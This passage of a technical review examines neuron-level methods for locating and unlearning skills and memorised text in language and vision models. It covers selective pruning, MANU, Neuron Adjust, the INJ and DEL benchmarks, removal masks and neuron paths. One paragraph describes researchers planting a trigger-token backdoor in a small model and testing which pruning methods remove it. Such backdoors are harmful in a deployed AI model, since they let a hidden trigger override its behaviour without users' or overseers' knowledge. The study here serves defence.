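Attention heads also pass information through vectors, and the same method can prune the components of these vectors. To compare the two kinds of neuron, Pochinkov and Schoots measured the drop in accuracy on code and the drop on general text, and took the largest gap between them during the 50 rounds.

| Model | Dropout in training | Feed-forward neurons | Attention neurons |
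|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B | Yes | 59.6 | 28.4 |
| Galactica-1.3B | Yes | 52.4 | 41.7 |
| RoBERTa-355M | Yes | 58.3 | 41.5 |
| Pythia-1.4B | No | 46.2 | 46.6 |

Pruning feed-forward neurons separated code from general text better than pruning attention neurons in three models, and the two performed equally well in Pythia. In a separate test, pruning whole attention heads was worse than pruning either kind of neuron, with gaps of 15 to 19 points on the measure that skips common tokens.

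Pythia was the only one of the four models trained without dropout, which sets a random share of activations to zero at each training step so that the network cannot rely too much on any one of them. Pochinkov and Schoots had expected dropout to produce redundant neurons and make skills harder to separate. They found that skills were easier to separate in the models trained with dropout, and suggested that it makes neurons more specialised.

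Some work on very small networks supports this. Pona (2023), in *superposition and dropout*, found that dropout generally reduced superposition, except when the features differed in importance and were often active together. In superposition, a network represents more features than it has neurons, and each neuron takes part in several. A related post, *dropout can create a privileged basis in the relu output*, examines whether dropout aligns features with single neurons in a network where nothing else would favour those directions over others.

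Evidence from language models suggests the opposite. Liu, Bauer and Manning (2025), in *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining*, trained otherwise matching models with and without dropout. Their BERT models were slightly easier to edit without it, and they suggested that dropout makes knowledge less localised. This comparison isolates the effect of dropout better, since Pythia differs from the other three models in much more than dropout. However, ease of editing is only an indirect sign of where knowledge is stored.

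The dropout explanation also fits the table imperfectly. Pythia's feed-forward neurons separated the two abilities 6 to 13 points less well than those of the other models, but its attention neurons separated them 5 to 18 points better. Dropout in feed-forward layers might explain the first difference but does not obviously explain the second.

### What a smooth curve shows

In these experiments, accuracy fell fairly smoothly as more neurons were removed. Distributed storage would produce a gradual decline, but so could localised storage, because coding is a collection of many abilities and an average over them can fall smoothly even if each one is localised. Suppose coding consists of 1,000 pieces of knowledge, each entirely dependent on its own five neurons. Removing one set of five after another would lower average performance by 0.1% of its original value each time, producing a straight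 line.

Each round also removed too many neurons to reveal small groups. OPT-6.7B has 32 feed-forward layers of 16,384 neurons, so each round removed about 10,500, whereas Dai and colleagues had looked for two to five per fact. A sharp loss of one fact would not show up in the average.

Separating a broad skill from others is weaker evidence about where knowledge is stored than locating a single fact, because the two datasets differ in many ways. Code and prose have different vocabulary, punctuation, line lengths and layout. A neuron that detects semicolons would get a high ratio, and removing it would lower accuracy on code, yet it might hold no knowledge of programming. A test of a single fact can use much more closely matched prompts. Prompts about the capitals of Ireland and France differ in little except the fact in question, so a neuron that matters for only one of them is a better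 candidate for storing that fact.

In *Modularity in Transformers*, Pochinkov, Jones and Rahman (2024) provide some evidence that the ratio reflects differences in the input. They applied it to Mistral 7B and to an image classifier, then repeated the selection in untrained copies with random weights. An untrained model has no skills to store, but the overlap between the neurons selected for different subjects still correlated with the overlap in the trained model.

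Pochinkov and colleagues took this as support for a weak form of the lottery ticket hypothesis, the idea that a randomly initialised network already contains useful subnetworks. A simpler explanation is that similar texts contain similar words, which activate similar neurons whatever the weights. After training, most overlaps in Mistral shrank, but those between closely related collections, such as two sets of medical papers, stayed the same or grew. The experiment used only one randomly initialised copy of each model.

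The target for pruning Mistral was a 20% drop in next-token accuracy on one type of text, which required removing an average of 3.4% of the neurons. Some side effects were what one would expect if the selected neurons served a particular subject. Pruning for medical papers from PubMed Central cut accuracy on professional medicine exam questions to 65% of its original level. Other side effects are hard to explain this way. Pruning for philosophy papers cut accuracy on European Parliament proceedings to 44% of its original level, although pruning for the proceedings themselves cut it only to 78%.

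A sudden fall in accuracy can also mislead, because the pruning may have removed neurons that the whole model depends on. Pochinkov and Schoots used selective pruning to make Llama 2 7B produce fewer toxic comments. Removing 0.5% of its feed-forward neurons and 0.5% of its attention neurons cut the share of toxic comments from 1.5% to zero, while accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, fell only from 33.6% to 33.0%. After a second round of the same size, MMLU accuracy fell to zero and perplexity rose above 100,000. The second round had evidently removed neurons like the "keystone" neurons described earlier. Pochinkov and Schoots suspected that these neurons have very large activations, which interact with the steps that rescale the model's vectors.

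### MANU: the ratio in models that also read images

In *Modality-Aware Neuron Pruning for Unlearning in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Liu, Dou and colleagues (2025) studied models that take both images and text. They found that existing unlearning methods often stopped a model from answering questions about a person when the question came with a picture, but worked less well when the question was text alone. Their method, MANU, keeps the forget-to-retain ratio but changes the measures used to calculate it.

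Let a_image be a neuron's mean absolute activation on prompts with an image and text, and a_text its mean on prompts with text alone. The first measure is

I_abs = |a_image − a_text| / (a_image + a_text + ε)

The frequency measure has the same form but counts the prompts on which the activation exceeds a threshold. The root-mean-square measure is the square root of a similar fraction built from squared activations. The fourth measure combines the variances for the two kinds of prompt. MANU scores each neuron by dividing the sum of the four measures on the forget set by their sum on the retain set. It then zeroes the weights of the top-scoring neurons in both the language and vision parts of the model.

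These measures give higher scores to neurons whose activation differs between the two kinds of prompt. A neuron with an average activation of 2 on both gets an I_abs of zero, even if it is essential to the facts the model should forget. A neuron with averages of 0.02 and 0 gets almost 1 when ε is very small. MANU may therefore miss neurons that store a fact used with both kinds of prompt, which are the most important ones to find for complete removal. The variance measure could still detect them. Unlike the other three, it has no upper limit, so it can dominate the sum in neurons with large activations.

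Liu and colleagues tested MANU on fictional personal profiles that they had taught to two models, LLaVA-1.5-7B and Idefics2-8B. The table shows accuracy on multiple-choice questions when the task was to remove 10% of the profiles from LLaVA.

| Neurons zeroed | Profiles to forget | Profiles to keep | Real celebrities |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.15% | 46.68% | 51.80% |
| 2% | 38.36% | 44.89% | 48.02% |
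| 5% | 37.79% | 41.60% | 45.04% |
| 10% | 34.81% | 34.22% | 43.10% |

Zeroing the first 2% of neurons produced most of the useful forgetting. Going from 2% to 10% lowered accuracy by another 3.6 points on the forget set and 10.7 points on the retain set, so the extra neurons mattered more for the profiles the model should have kept. In Idefics2, zeroing 2% reduced accuracy from 54.48% to 36.49% on the forget set and from 47.52% to 43.95% on the retain set.

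Gradient ascent, which trains a model to do worse on the forget set, left LLaVA with 43.85% on the forget set and 41.91% on the retain set, so it both forgot less and retained less than MANU. When the model had to forget 15% of the profiles, gradient ascent forgot slightly more than MANU but did much more damage to the rest. MANU also reduced performance more evenly across questions with and without pictures.

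In their main comparison, Liu and colleagues tested MANU against four training methods and an instruction not to reveal personal information. The comparison did not include pruning random neurons or using the simpler ratio of Pochinkov and Schoots, so it does not show how much the new measures contributed. Liu and colleagues called the work preliminary and left tests against deliberate attacks for later. Researchers have since used MANU as a baseline for selecting neuron paths. *PPU-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for removing only part of what a vision-language model knows about a person, also includes MANU.

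### Neuron Adjust: moving an activation instead of deleting it

Zeroing a neuron disables it in every context, including those where it is useful. In *Effective Skill Unlearning through Intervention and Abstention*, Li, Sun and Weng (2025) found neurons in Google's small Gemma model that responded strongly to both programming keywords and numbers. Zeroing such a neuron to remove coding could damage arithmetic. Their alternative, Neuron Adjust, changes a neuron's value only when it looks typical of that neuron's values on the forget set.

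The method works on the number that enters the neuron's nonlinear function. For each neuron, Li and colleagues recorded this number on both datasets and fitted two normal distributions, one with mean μ_f and standard deviation σ_f for the forget set, and one with μ_r and σ_r for the retain set. When the model later produces a value v, the method compares the probability density of v under each distribution, p_f and p_r. If p_r is at least as large, v stays as it is. Otherwise, with probability p_f/(p_f + p_r), the method replaces v with

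v_new = μ_r − σ_r (v − μ_f)/σ_f

Suppose the forget mean is 2, the retain mean is 0 and both standard deviations are 1. A value of 0.5 fits the retain distribution better, so it does not change. A value of 3 is about 55 times as likely under the forget distribution, so the method changes it with a probability of 98%. This value is one standard deviation above the forget mean, so its replacement is −1, one standard deviation below the retain mean. Li and colleagues added this reversal of direction as a penalty. In a layer that uses ReLU, an input of −1 gives an activation of zero, so here the method switches the neuron off for one token without disabling it for the next.

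Li and colleagues adjusted the 0.5% to 3% of neurons with the largest difference in means, and compared the results with selective pruning on school mathematics and Python problems. Selective pruning could remove mathematics and keep coding. When it was used to remove coding and keep mathematics, the model produced nonsense after losing only 0.01% of its neurons, which would be about 46 in Llama 3 8B. They attributed this to neurons that the two skills share. The collapse of Llama 2 suggests another explanation, that the selection included neurons needed for any output. Mathematics problems are a narrow retain set and may not have protected those neurons.

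Neuron Adjust could remove either skill. Adjusting more neurons produced more forgetting with little effect on MMLU, though removing mathematics also removed some coding ability. Li and colleagues ran each experiment three times and reported the best result, which makes the method look somewhat better than it is. Neuron Adjust was less selective with languages. It could remove English, Spanish or Hindi without significant damage to the others, but removing German, Chinese, Vietnamese or Arabic significantly damaged at least one other language.

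They traced part of this problem to treating each neuron separately. A query unrelated to the forget set can still produce a few activations that look typical of that set, and Neuron Adjust will change them. Their second method, Key Space Detection, checks all of a layer's activations together. It uses the forget set to define a range for each neuron, and if every activation falls within its range, the model stops and returns a message that the query is not valid. These refusals usually cut performance on the unwanted skill by more than 80% and performance elsewhere by less than 10%. Both methods leave the weights intact, so anyone who can run the model without them can recover the skill.

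In *Causal Routing for Unlearning*, Prenkaj, D'Angelo and colleagues (2026) used training to determine when to intervene. They ranked units by how much their activity varied across the forget set, then trained small networks to multiply each selected unit by a number between 0 and 1 at every token. These units are components of the vector that passes between blocks, not neurons in the sense used here. On one benchmark, the multipliers averaged 0.01 to 0.06 on text the model should forget and 0.79 to 0.85 on other text. On a second benchmark, recall of the unwanted knowledge under adversarial questioning was 0.052, compared with 0.250 for the best competing method.

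Prenkaj and colleagues concluded that the knowledge was gone rather than harder to reach, but the original model is unchanged, so removing the added networks would restore the knowledge. Their results also give little evidence about which units held it. The training objective depends only on the average multiplier in each block, so two solutions that suppress different selected units by the same average amount score equally.

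## Five scoring methods tested on memorised text

Chang and colleagues used memorised passages, which a model can recite word for word, to compare five ways of scoring neurons. A memorised passage is a more precise target than a skill such as coding, because it has only one correct continuation. Earlier studies often judged a scoring method by retraining the parameters it selected and checking whether the model's answer changed. Chang and colleagues considered this weak evidence, since retraining the wrong parameters can also change the answer. They built one benchmark in which they knew the right neurons in advance, and another in which they changed the model only by zeroing neurons.

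### The INJ and DEL benchmarks

In INJ (from "inject"), Chang and colleagues chose where the model stores a text. They took 156 sentences defining things that became well known in 2021, such as the Gamma variant of the coronavirus. All the models were trained on older data. For each sentence, they took a fresh copy of the model, picked 1% or 0.1% of its feed-forward neurons at random, and trained only those neurons' output weights until the model had learned the sentence almost perfectly. They then used each scoring rule to select the top k% of neurons in every layer and measured its recall, the share of the trained neurons that it found.

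DEL (from "delete") uses passages that models memorised during ordinary training. For each of two Pythia models, Chang and colleagues collected 505 passages whose first 32 tokens prompted the model to reproduce the next 48 almost exactly. OpenAI has not released the training data of GPT-2 XL, so the researchers searched for memorised passages by hand and found 105, including poems, famous quotations, licence terms and the signs of the zodiac in order.

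They scored the neurons on one passage at a time, then zeroed the top-scoring 0.1% or 0.5% in every layer except the lowest. They measured how much accuracy fell on the target passage and on the other memorised passages, and how much perplexity rose on 2,048 samples of ordinary text. The other memorised passages serve as a retain set for the test, but none of the five scoring methods uses them.

### Three single-neuron scores and two masks

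The leave-one-out score, which Chang and colleagues call Zero-Out, is the most direct of the five. It measures how much setting one neuron to zero raises the model's error on the passage.

Activation size takes the least compute of the five methods. It multiplies a neuron's absolute activation |mᵢ| by the length of its output vector vᵢ and averages the result over the continuation. This measures how much the neuron adds to its layer's output, but not whether the addition favours the right word.

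The third score is integrated gradients, the method used to find knowledge neurons, averaged over the tokens of the continuation. Chang and colleagues raised all of a layer's activations from zero together.

The remaining two, Slimming and Hard Concrete, are joint scores adapted from work on making networks smaller. Both multiply every activation mᵢ by a mask value zᵢ between 0 and 1. The model's weights stay fixed while training adjusts all the mask values at once. Slimming starts with every zᵢ at 1 and minimises

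L(z) + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + zₙ)

L(z) is the model's average error on the passage's continuation with the mask in place. The first term therefore preserves the model's ability to recite the passage, while the second pushes mask values towards zero, and the constant λ sets the balance between them. The mask value of a neuron that contributes little to the recitation falls towards zero. Each neuron's score is its final mask value.

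Slimming tends to leave most mask values somewhere between 0 and 1, whereas the benchmark switches each neuron fully on or off. Hard Concrete reduces this mismatch by adding randomness. Each neuron has a learned parameter aᵢ. At each training step, the method draws a random number u between 0 and 1 and computes

ẑᵢ = σ([log(u/(1 − u)) + log aᵢ]/β)

zᵢ = 1.2ẑᵢ − 0.1, cut off at 0 and 1

The function σ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, and a smaller β pushes the values of ẑᵢ closer to the two ends. The second line stretches this range slightly, then sets values below 0 to 0 and values above 1 to 1. A ẑᵢ of 0.05 becomes exactly 0, 0.95 becomes exactly 1, and 0.5 stays at 0.5. The penalty is the expected number of neurons with non-zero mask values. The final score is aᵢ/(1 + aᵢ).

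Scoring the neurons for one passage in Pythia-6.9B on a single graphics processor took about 0.3 seconds with activation size, 12 seconds with Slimming, a minute with Hard Concrete, 43 minutes with integrated gradients and 8.5 hours with leave-one-out. At that rate, leave-one-out would have taken almost six months for 500 passages, so Chang and colleagues did not run it on that model.

### Trained to keep, judged by removal

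Slimming and Hard Concrete both search for a small set of neurons that is sufficient for reciting the passage. The keep-only test checks for this, but DEL uses the removal test. If the model holds a second copy of the passage, it may still recite it after those neurons are removed.

The masks are also trained without regard to other text. Reciting a poem requires neurons that handle English grammar as well as any that store the poem, so a mask that preserves the recital tends to keep both. Zeroing the neurons it keeps will therefore probably erase the poem incompletely and do some damage to other passages. Both occurred, but zeroing the neurons chosen by the masks still erased more than zeroing those chosen by the single-neuron scores.

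### Finding the injected neurons

The table gives recall in INJ when Chang and colleagues trained 0.1% of the neurons and each rule selected 0.1%.

| Score | GPT-2 small | GPT-2 XL | Pythia-2.8B | Pythia-6.9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard Concrete | 56.4% | 47.5% | 48.5% | 46.4% |
| Slimming | 58.9% | 35.4% | 48.3% | 48.5% |
| Leave-one-out | 54.1% | 14.3% | 16.5% | not run |
| Integrated gradients | 53.5% | 13.8% | 18.0% | 29.3% |
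| Activation size | 11.1% | 7.5% | 21.6% | 34.0% |
| Random | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

Every scoring method did far better than chance, and the mask methods did best. When the methods could select five times as many neurons in Pythia-6.9B, Hard Concrete, a mask method, found 82.3% of the trained neurons, and integrated gradients found 39.6%.

The scoring methods may have been right to miss some of the neurons. Chang and colleagues acknowledged that not every trained neuron necessarily helps to store the sentence. Only the output weights could change, so a neuron whose activation stays near zero throughout the sentence contributes almost nothing, whatever its new weights are, and a good score should leave it out.

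This design probably helps activation size, which beat integrated gradients in both Pythia models in the table. Integrated gradients did better when Chang and colleagues trained 1% of the neurons and selected 1%. Their claim that the two benchmarks rank the methods consistently is therefore better supported for the masks than for the scores ranked below them.

### Erasing a memorised passage

The next table shows the DEL results for Pythia-6.9B, which started with 99.7% accuracy on the memorised passages. The middle columns give the loss of accuracy in percentage points.

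| Score | Target, 0.1% zeroed | Others, 0.1% zeroed | Target, 0.5% zeroed | Others, 0.5% zeroed | Rise in perplexity, 0.5% zeroed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard Concrete | 29.2 | 3.8 | 57.7 | 14.7 | 0.52 |
| Slimming | 24.1 | 4.2 | 48.7 | 11.3 | 0.58 |
| Integrated gradients | 16.9 | 2.3 | 32.3 | 4.9 | 0.37 |
| Activation size | 11.5 | 2.5 | 26.8 | 8.1 | 0.45 |
| Random | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.02 |

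Zeroing 0.5% of the neurons removes about 2,500 of them, whereas Dai and colleagues looked for only a handful per fact in BERT. Zeroing the same number of random neurons changed almost nothing, so all the scoring methods identified neurons that mattered. Perplexity on ordinary text rose by at most about a tenth from its starting value of 5.24.

Chang and colleagues described a trade-off in which the masks erased more of the target and integrated gradients did less harm elsewhere. Much of that difference comes from comparing the methods at the same number of neurons. Zeroing the 0.1% of neurons chosen by the Hard Concrete mask lowered the target by 29.2 points and the other passages by 3.8. Zeroing the 0.5% chosen by integrated gradients did similar damage to the target and lowered the other passages by 4.9 points.

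In Pythia-2.8B, integrated gradients was more selective by the same comparison. Zeroing the 0.1% of neurons chosen by Hard Concrete lowered recall of the target text by 29.0 points and of the other texts by 3.7. Zeroing the 0.5% chosen by integrated gradients lowered recall by 30.3 and 2.1 points respectively. Hard Concrete needed about a fifth as many neurons for a similar amount of forgetting, but neither method was consistently more selective.

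The extra neurons were also less specific to the target. With Hard Concrete, zeroing 0.5% of neurons instead of 0.1% doubled the loss on the target in Pythia-6.9B and nearly quadrupled the loss on other passages. Selective pruning showed a similar pattern with code, where the first neurons removed were the most specialised.

After the largest removal, the model still correctly predicted about 42% of the target's tokens. But Chang and colleagues supplied the correct preceding tokens at every step, which makes the task much easier than reciting. *Output Vector Editing for Memorization Mitigation in Large Language Models* (Hakimi, Lei and colleagues, 2026) used a similar measure to find 6,831 passages that OLMo-7B appeared to have memorised. The model reproduced only 634 of them when it had to continue from its own output, although this second test also required a closer match. A model with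 42% accuracy in DEL would almost certainly fail to recite the passage, so the benchmark understates how much of the ability to recite is lost. The remaining correct predictions may come from leftover memory or from ordinary skill at guessing the next word.

### Why single-neuron scores fell behind

Leave-one-out measures the exact effect of zeroing each neuron alone, but it did not find the groups of neurons whose removal did the most damage. Chang and colleagues attributed the masks' success to their being learned for many neurons at once.

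The comparison with integrated gradients supports this explanation. In GPT-2 XL, zeroing the 0.5% of neurons with the highest leave-one-out scores reduced recall of the target by 46.1 points, compared with 40.8 for integrated gradients. In Pythia-2.8B, integrated gradients produced the larger drop, 30.3 points compared with 25.9. Measuring each neuron's effect exactly was therefore not consistently better than estimating it from gradients, which suggests that the weakness comes from scoring neurons separately.

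The INJ results are a second piece of evidence. When Chang and colleagues trained 0.1% of the neurons in GPT-2 small, about 37, leave-one-out found 54.1% of them, almost as many as Hard Concrete. When they trained about 370 and selected the same number with each method, leave-one-out found only 24.9%, while Hard Concrete still found 49.5%. Single-neuron scores thus worked well when a few neurons held the sentence and poorly when many shared it.

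This pattern would appear if other neurons compensated for the zeroed one. A simpler explanation is that hundreds of neurons each contribute a little, so the change from zeroing one may be too small to rank reliably. The experiments do not distinguish between these explanations.

Tuning also favoured the masks. Chang and colleagues tuned each method on five passages per model and found that both masks were sensitive to their settings. Integrated gradients had less to gain because taking more steps did not improve it.

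### One layer against many

All the DEL tests zeroed the same share of neurons in each layer, so they could not show whether one layer mattered more than the rest. Chang and colleagues tested this in GPT-2 XL. They compared zeroing the top 0.1% of neurons in each of 47 layers, about 300 in total, with zeroing the top 300 in a single layer, or 4.7% of that layer.

Zeroing neurons chosen by integrated gradients across 47 layers cut accuracy on the target passage by 25.8 points. Zeroing the same number in a single layer reduced it less, except in the lowest layer, where accuracy on the other passages also fell sharply. Leave-one-out and activation size gave similar results. Zeroing five times as many neurons in one layer still reduced target accuracy less than the spread-out selection did, except in the lowest layers.

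Chang and colleagues inferred that the model stores a passage across many layers, with only a few important neurons in each. The result rules out storage in any single layer above the lowest few. It doesn't show that the layers contribute equally, because taking 300 neurons from one layer means going much further down that layer's ranking. They did not run the test with the masks, because the masks would have needed retraining for each layer.

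Scores from different layers are hard to compare. When Chang and colleagues ranked all of a model's neurons in one list, the methods mostly chose neurons from the lower layers, and recall in INJ was usually worse. For Hard Concrete in Pythia-6.9B, recall fell from 46.4% to 28.7%. High scores concentrated in a few layers are therefore poor evidence of where a model stores something.

More recent work found a larger role for the lower layers. In *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) estimated how much each layer contributed to learning and forgetting memorised passages during Pythia's training, and found that the lower layers contributed most to both. Intervening on a small set of influential parameters, mostly in the lower attention and feed-forward layers, removed memorised text from the final model. DEL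 would have missed part of this contribution because it skips the lowest layer to avoid damaging all recital.

DEL also does not examine attention heads. *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories* (2026) reports that models recited substantially less memorised text after losing attention heads they could spare on general text, while their performance on general text held steady or improved. Pruning guided by two different text collections removed different sets of heads, but removing either set reduced recitation. Recitation therefore seems to depend on many parts of the model, and a search confined to feed-forward neurons can find only some of them.

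### Passages that share neurons

When zeroing the neurons Hard Concrete selected for one passage damaged recall of other passages, those passages were often related to the first. Zeroing the neurons for one postal address in GPT-2 XL also reduced accuracy on other addresses. Removing poems, Shakespeare or Bible passages damaged recall of the others, and a small set of neurons affected recall of both the order of the zodiac signs and the order of the planets.

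Chang and colleagues left open whether the scores had failed to separate the passages or the model used the same neurons for them. The groups of passages that were confused were similar across scoring methods, which is easier to explain if the model uses the same neurons for the passages in a group. Chang and colleagues also found web pages that collected quotations from several poems and books. If such pages were in the training data, the model may have learned those passages together.

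In *Memorization Sinks*, Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025) tested this more directly by changing the text and keeping the scoring methods the same. They trained small models on 20,000 children's stories, each seen once, and 100 passages repeated 128 times. The repeated passages were ordinary stories in one version and stories with a sequence of random tokens attached in the other. They tried to erase the repeated material with a pruning method and integrated gradients.

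Both methods damaged the model's general ability more when they erased ordinary stories than when they erased random sequences. The difference was greatest for integrated gradients, which removed the random sequences very effectively but was less effective on the stories. Ghosal and colleagues concluded that models memorise natural text with the same mechanisms they use for language in general. They also proved, for a simplified linear network, that training favours reusing general features over storing the text separately.

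Part of the contrast has a simpler explanation. Ghosal and colleagues measured forgetting by the rise in error, which can go further for random tokens than for stories, because a model that has completely forgotten a story can still predict much of it from its knowledge of other stories. This does not explain the greater damage to the model's general ability, which remains good evidence for shared storage.

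### Masks trained on removal

If the scores were partly to blame, a better training objective should reduce the damage. Sakarvadia, Ajith and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Memorization In Language Models*, tried this on the passages that Chang and colleagues had collected from Pythia. Their masks switch off individual weights instead of whole neurons. One of them, Subnet, learns which weights to remove in order to raise the error on memorised passages. Another, BalancedSubnet, also uses a retain set of other text and minimises

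−(1 − w)L_f + wL_r

This is the usual unlearning goal, with the memorised passages as the forget set and w setting the balance. The difference is that training can only switch weights off. Unlike Slimming and Hard Concrete, both masks are trained directly for the removal test.

The table shows the share of passages that each model still recited exactly, together with its perplexity on other text.

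| Method | Unit removed | Recited, 2.8B | Perplexity, 2.8B | Recited, 6.9B | Perplexity, 6.9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | none | 53.5% | 22.0 | 89.3% | 19.5 |
| Activation size | neurons | 8.9% | 27.9 | 7.1% | 25.5 |
| Slimming | neurons | 31.9% | 23.2 | 58.0% | 20.1 |
| Hard Concrete | neurons | 8.7% | 31.8 | 13.7% | 27.0 |
| Subnet | weights | 9.9% | 30.1 | 3.2% | 29.4 |
| BalancedSubnet | weights | 9.1% | 23.0 | 6.5% | 22.7 |

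Comparing Subnet with BalancedSubnet is the most informative, because they differ mainly in the retain set, which only BalancedSubnet uses. Adding it reduced the rise in perplexity from 8.1 to 1.0 in the smaller model and from 10.0 to 3.3 in the larger one, with a similar amount of forgetting. Much of the damage from Subnet was therefore avoidable, and shared storage cannot account for all of it. But perplexity on general text does not measure whether BalancedSubnet could erase one poem and keep another.

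Sakarvadia and colleagues also concluded that removing weights works better than removing neurons, probably because it allows finer-grained edits. Their results support this less clearly. Subnet, which has no retain set, performed about as well as Hard Concrete in the smaller model. In the larger one, it removed more of the memorised text but did more damage. The comparison included no neuron mask trained on removal with a retain set, so BalancedSubnet's advantage may come more from its training objective than from removing weights instead of neurons.

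Sakarvadia and colleagues also tuned BalancedSubnet more, trying up to 72 combinations of settings, compared with 18 for Hard Concrete and five for activation size. They left out integrated gradients and leave-one-out at this scale because those methods needed too much time or memory.

Activation size had erased the least in DEL, but here it beat Hard Concrete on both measures in Pythia-6.9B. Unlike in DEL, a single edit had to erase a whole collection of passages, and the neuron methods typically removed 4% to 6% of the neurons instead of 0.5%. A rule that works well for erasing one passage may not work as well for several hundred.

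The ranking also changed with the kind of material. Sakarvadia and colleagues planted passages with randomly altered tokens in a four-layer language model, and zeroing the neurons picked by any of the five scores removed every memorised example. Leave-one-out did the least damage, raising perplexity only from 56.9 to 57.3. The researchers also planted a backdoor, a trigger token after which the model repeated one fixed token. None of the five scores weakened the backdoor. BalancedSubnet removed it completely but raised perplexity from 63.2 to 71.9.

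### Erasing passages outside the forget set

A mask trained on a list of passages to forget (the forget set) might select the weights used to recite memorised text in general, or only those used to recite the listed passages. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, tested BalancedSubnet on the 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo-2, a model with public training data. Exact recitation fell from 99.9% to 6.0% on passages from the same source as the forget set. It fell only to 60.0% on historical quotations, which were not in the forget set.

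Merullo and colleagues compared the mask with an edit that needs no forget set. They split feed-forward weight matrices into components and deleted those that least affected the model's average error. They reasoned that a component serving only a few memorised passages matters little on average. This edit reduced recital to 3.4% on the first set and 16.1% on the quotations, with slightly lower perplexity than BalancedSubnet.

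The ways a model recites different passages therefore have something in common that a mask trained on particular examples largely misses. The deleted components also had other uses. Without them, scores on arithmetic tests fell to between 66% and 74% of their original level, and scores on questions that required remembered facts to between 74% and 86%. Merullo and colleagues considered memorisation hard to pinpoint and probably highly distributed.

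Zeroing may limit how well even a good scoring method works. Hakimi and colleagues kept the selected neurons active but rewrote their output vectors to lower the probability of particular words in the passage. After at most five such changes per passage, OLMo-7B still produced 24.5% of the 634 passages in at least one of 21 attempts. Zeroing neurons was substantially less effective, so a neuron can be a good place to intervene even when zeroing it has little effect.

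The rewritten neurons suppress the passage, but the model may still store it, and Hakimi and colleagues did not claim to have removed the underlying information. The changes also turned 19.3% of the model's correct predictions of the same words in other contexts into errors. Editing 100 passages one after another raised perplexity by an average of 52.9 from a starting value of 16.6.

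## How a path of neurons across layers is scored

Learned masks score many neurons together, but they must be trained again for each new passage. A neuron path is a set of neurons, usually one from each layer, that can be scored with gradients instead. The experimenter scales all the activations in the path at once to get a joint score. Researchers first used the method on image classifiers and later adapted it to unlearning.

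### Scaling a whole path at once

In *Discovering Influential Neuron Path in Vision Transformers*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and process them much as a language model processes tokens. They first applied the knowledge-neuron score to two such models, ViT-B-16 and MAE-B-16. The two have nearly the same structure and finished their training on the same photographs, yet their high-scoring neurons had almost opposite distributions across the layers. Wang and colleagues concluded that single-neuron scores miss part of the flow of information, and argued that every layer should contain at least one important neuron. This inference is weak because the models began their training on different tasks and may rely on neurons in different layers.

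Their joint score for one neuron in each of layers 1 to N is

score = (ā₁ + … + ā_N) × ∫₀¹ [g₁(α) + … + g_N(α)] dα

Here āₗ is the actual activation of the selected neuron in layer l. The fraction α rises from 0 to 1 and scales all N activations at once. The slope gₗ(α) is the change in the correct label's probability per unit change in the layer-l neuron's activation, measured with every selected neuron set to α times its actual activation. In practice, a sum over 20 steps replaces the integral. For a single neuron, the score is the same as the knowledge-neuron score.

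ViT-B-16 has 12 layers of 3,072 neurons, so there are about 7 × 10⁴¹ possible paths with one neuron per layer. Wang and colleagues therefore used a greedy search. It scores each neuron in the first layer alone and keeps the best one. It then scores each neuron in the second layer together with the one it kept, and so on up to the last layer. The search computes only 36,864 scores.

For each image, they zeroed the neurons on the path and measured the change in accuracy. They compared this with zeroing the most active neuron in each layer, and with zeroing the path chosen by an earlier score called influence patterns, which multiplies the slopes that link each neuron to the next. The table gives the change in percentage points and, in the last column, the path's average joint score.

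| Model | Largest activation | Influence pattern | Neuron path | Joint score of path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B-16 | +0.07 | −0.50 | −2.40 | 0.41 |
| ViT-B-32 | −0.15 | −1.24 | −3.81 | 0.66 |
| ViT-L-32 | +0.16 | −1.41 | −5.28 | 1.01 |
| MAE-B-16 | −2.80 | −15.67 | −26.50 | 0.01 |

Zeroing the neuron path did the most damage in every model. In MAE-B-16, zeroing 12 neurons spoiled more than a quarter of all predictions. Doubling the activations on the path raised accuracy by 2.0 to 7.3 points, while doubling those of the most active neurons lowered it slightly. This gain can't be used in practice, because the search needs each image's correct label to find the path.

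The only single-neuron baseline in the comparison chooses neurons by activation, a method that also did badly at finding knowledge neurons in BERT. Wang and colleagues did not zero either the neurons with the highest knowledge-neuron scores or random neurons, so the experiment does not show how much of the gain comes from scoring neurons jointly and how much from using gradients.

The path's advantage over activation nearly disappeared in a test that kept only the selected feed-forward neurons. Wang and colleagues counted which neurons appeared most often on the paths of 40 images from each class, then tested the model on 10 other images. Keeping five neurons per layer and zeroing all the other feed-forward neurons left an accuracy of 54.1%, compared with 53.2% when they chose the five by activation. They left the attention layers intact and did not compare the results with keeping five random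 neurons, so much of that accuracy may not depend on which neurons were kept. The choice of neurons also depended on the test image's true class, which may have pushed the model towards the right answer. That would help explain why keeping more than five neurons per layer lowered accuracy.

The joint scores in the table do not correspond to the damage across models. MAE-B-16 has by far the smallest score and the largest loss. The average for ViT-L-32 is above 1, although a probability cannot fall by more than 1. The formula therefore does not measure the probability lost when the whole path is set to zero.

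### MIP-Editor's scores for text and images

Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-Modal Unlearning via Influential Neuron Path Editing in Multimodal Large Language Models*, brought neuron paths to unlearning. Their method, MIP-Editor, finds one path in the language layers and another in the vision layers of a model that takes both images and text. It zeroes the neurons on both paths and then retrains them. The text score is

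text score = (ā₁ + … + ā_N) × Σₖ [g₁(k/m) + … + g_N(k/m)]

Here m is the number of steps, and k runs from 1 to m. The slopes are now those of the probability of the expected answer. This is the score of Wang and colleagues without the division by m, so every score is m times larger and the ranking is unchanged.

The paper also gives the text score as an integral, which disagrees with the sum above. The integral runs up to the neuron's actual activation, and the formula then multiplies it by that activation again. With equal average slopes, an activation of 4 would count 16 times as much as an activation of 1, instead of four times as much, as in the sum.

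For the vision layers, MIP-Editor uses squared slopes:

image score = (z̄₁ + … + z̄_N) × Σₖ [h₁(k/m)² + … + h_N(k/m)²]

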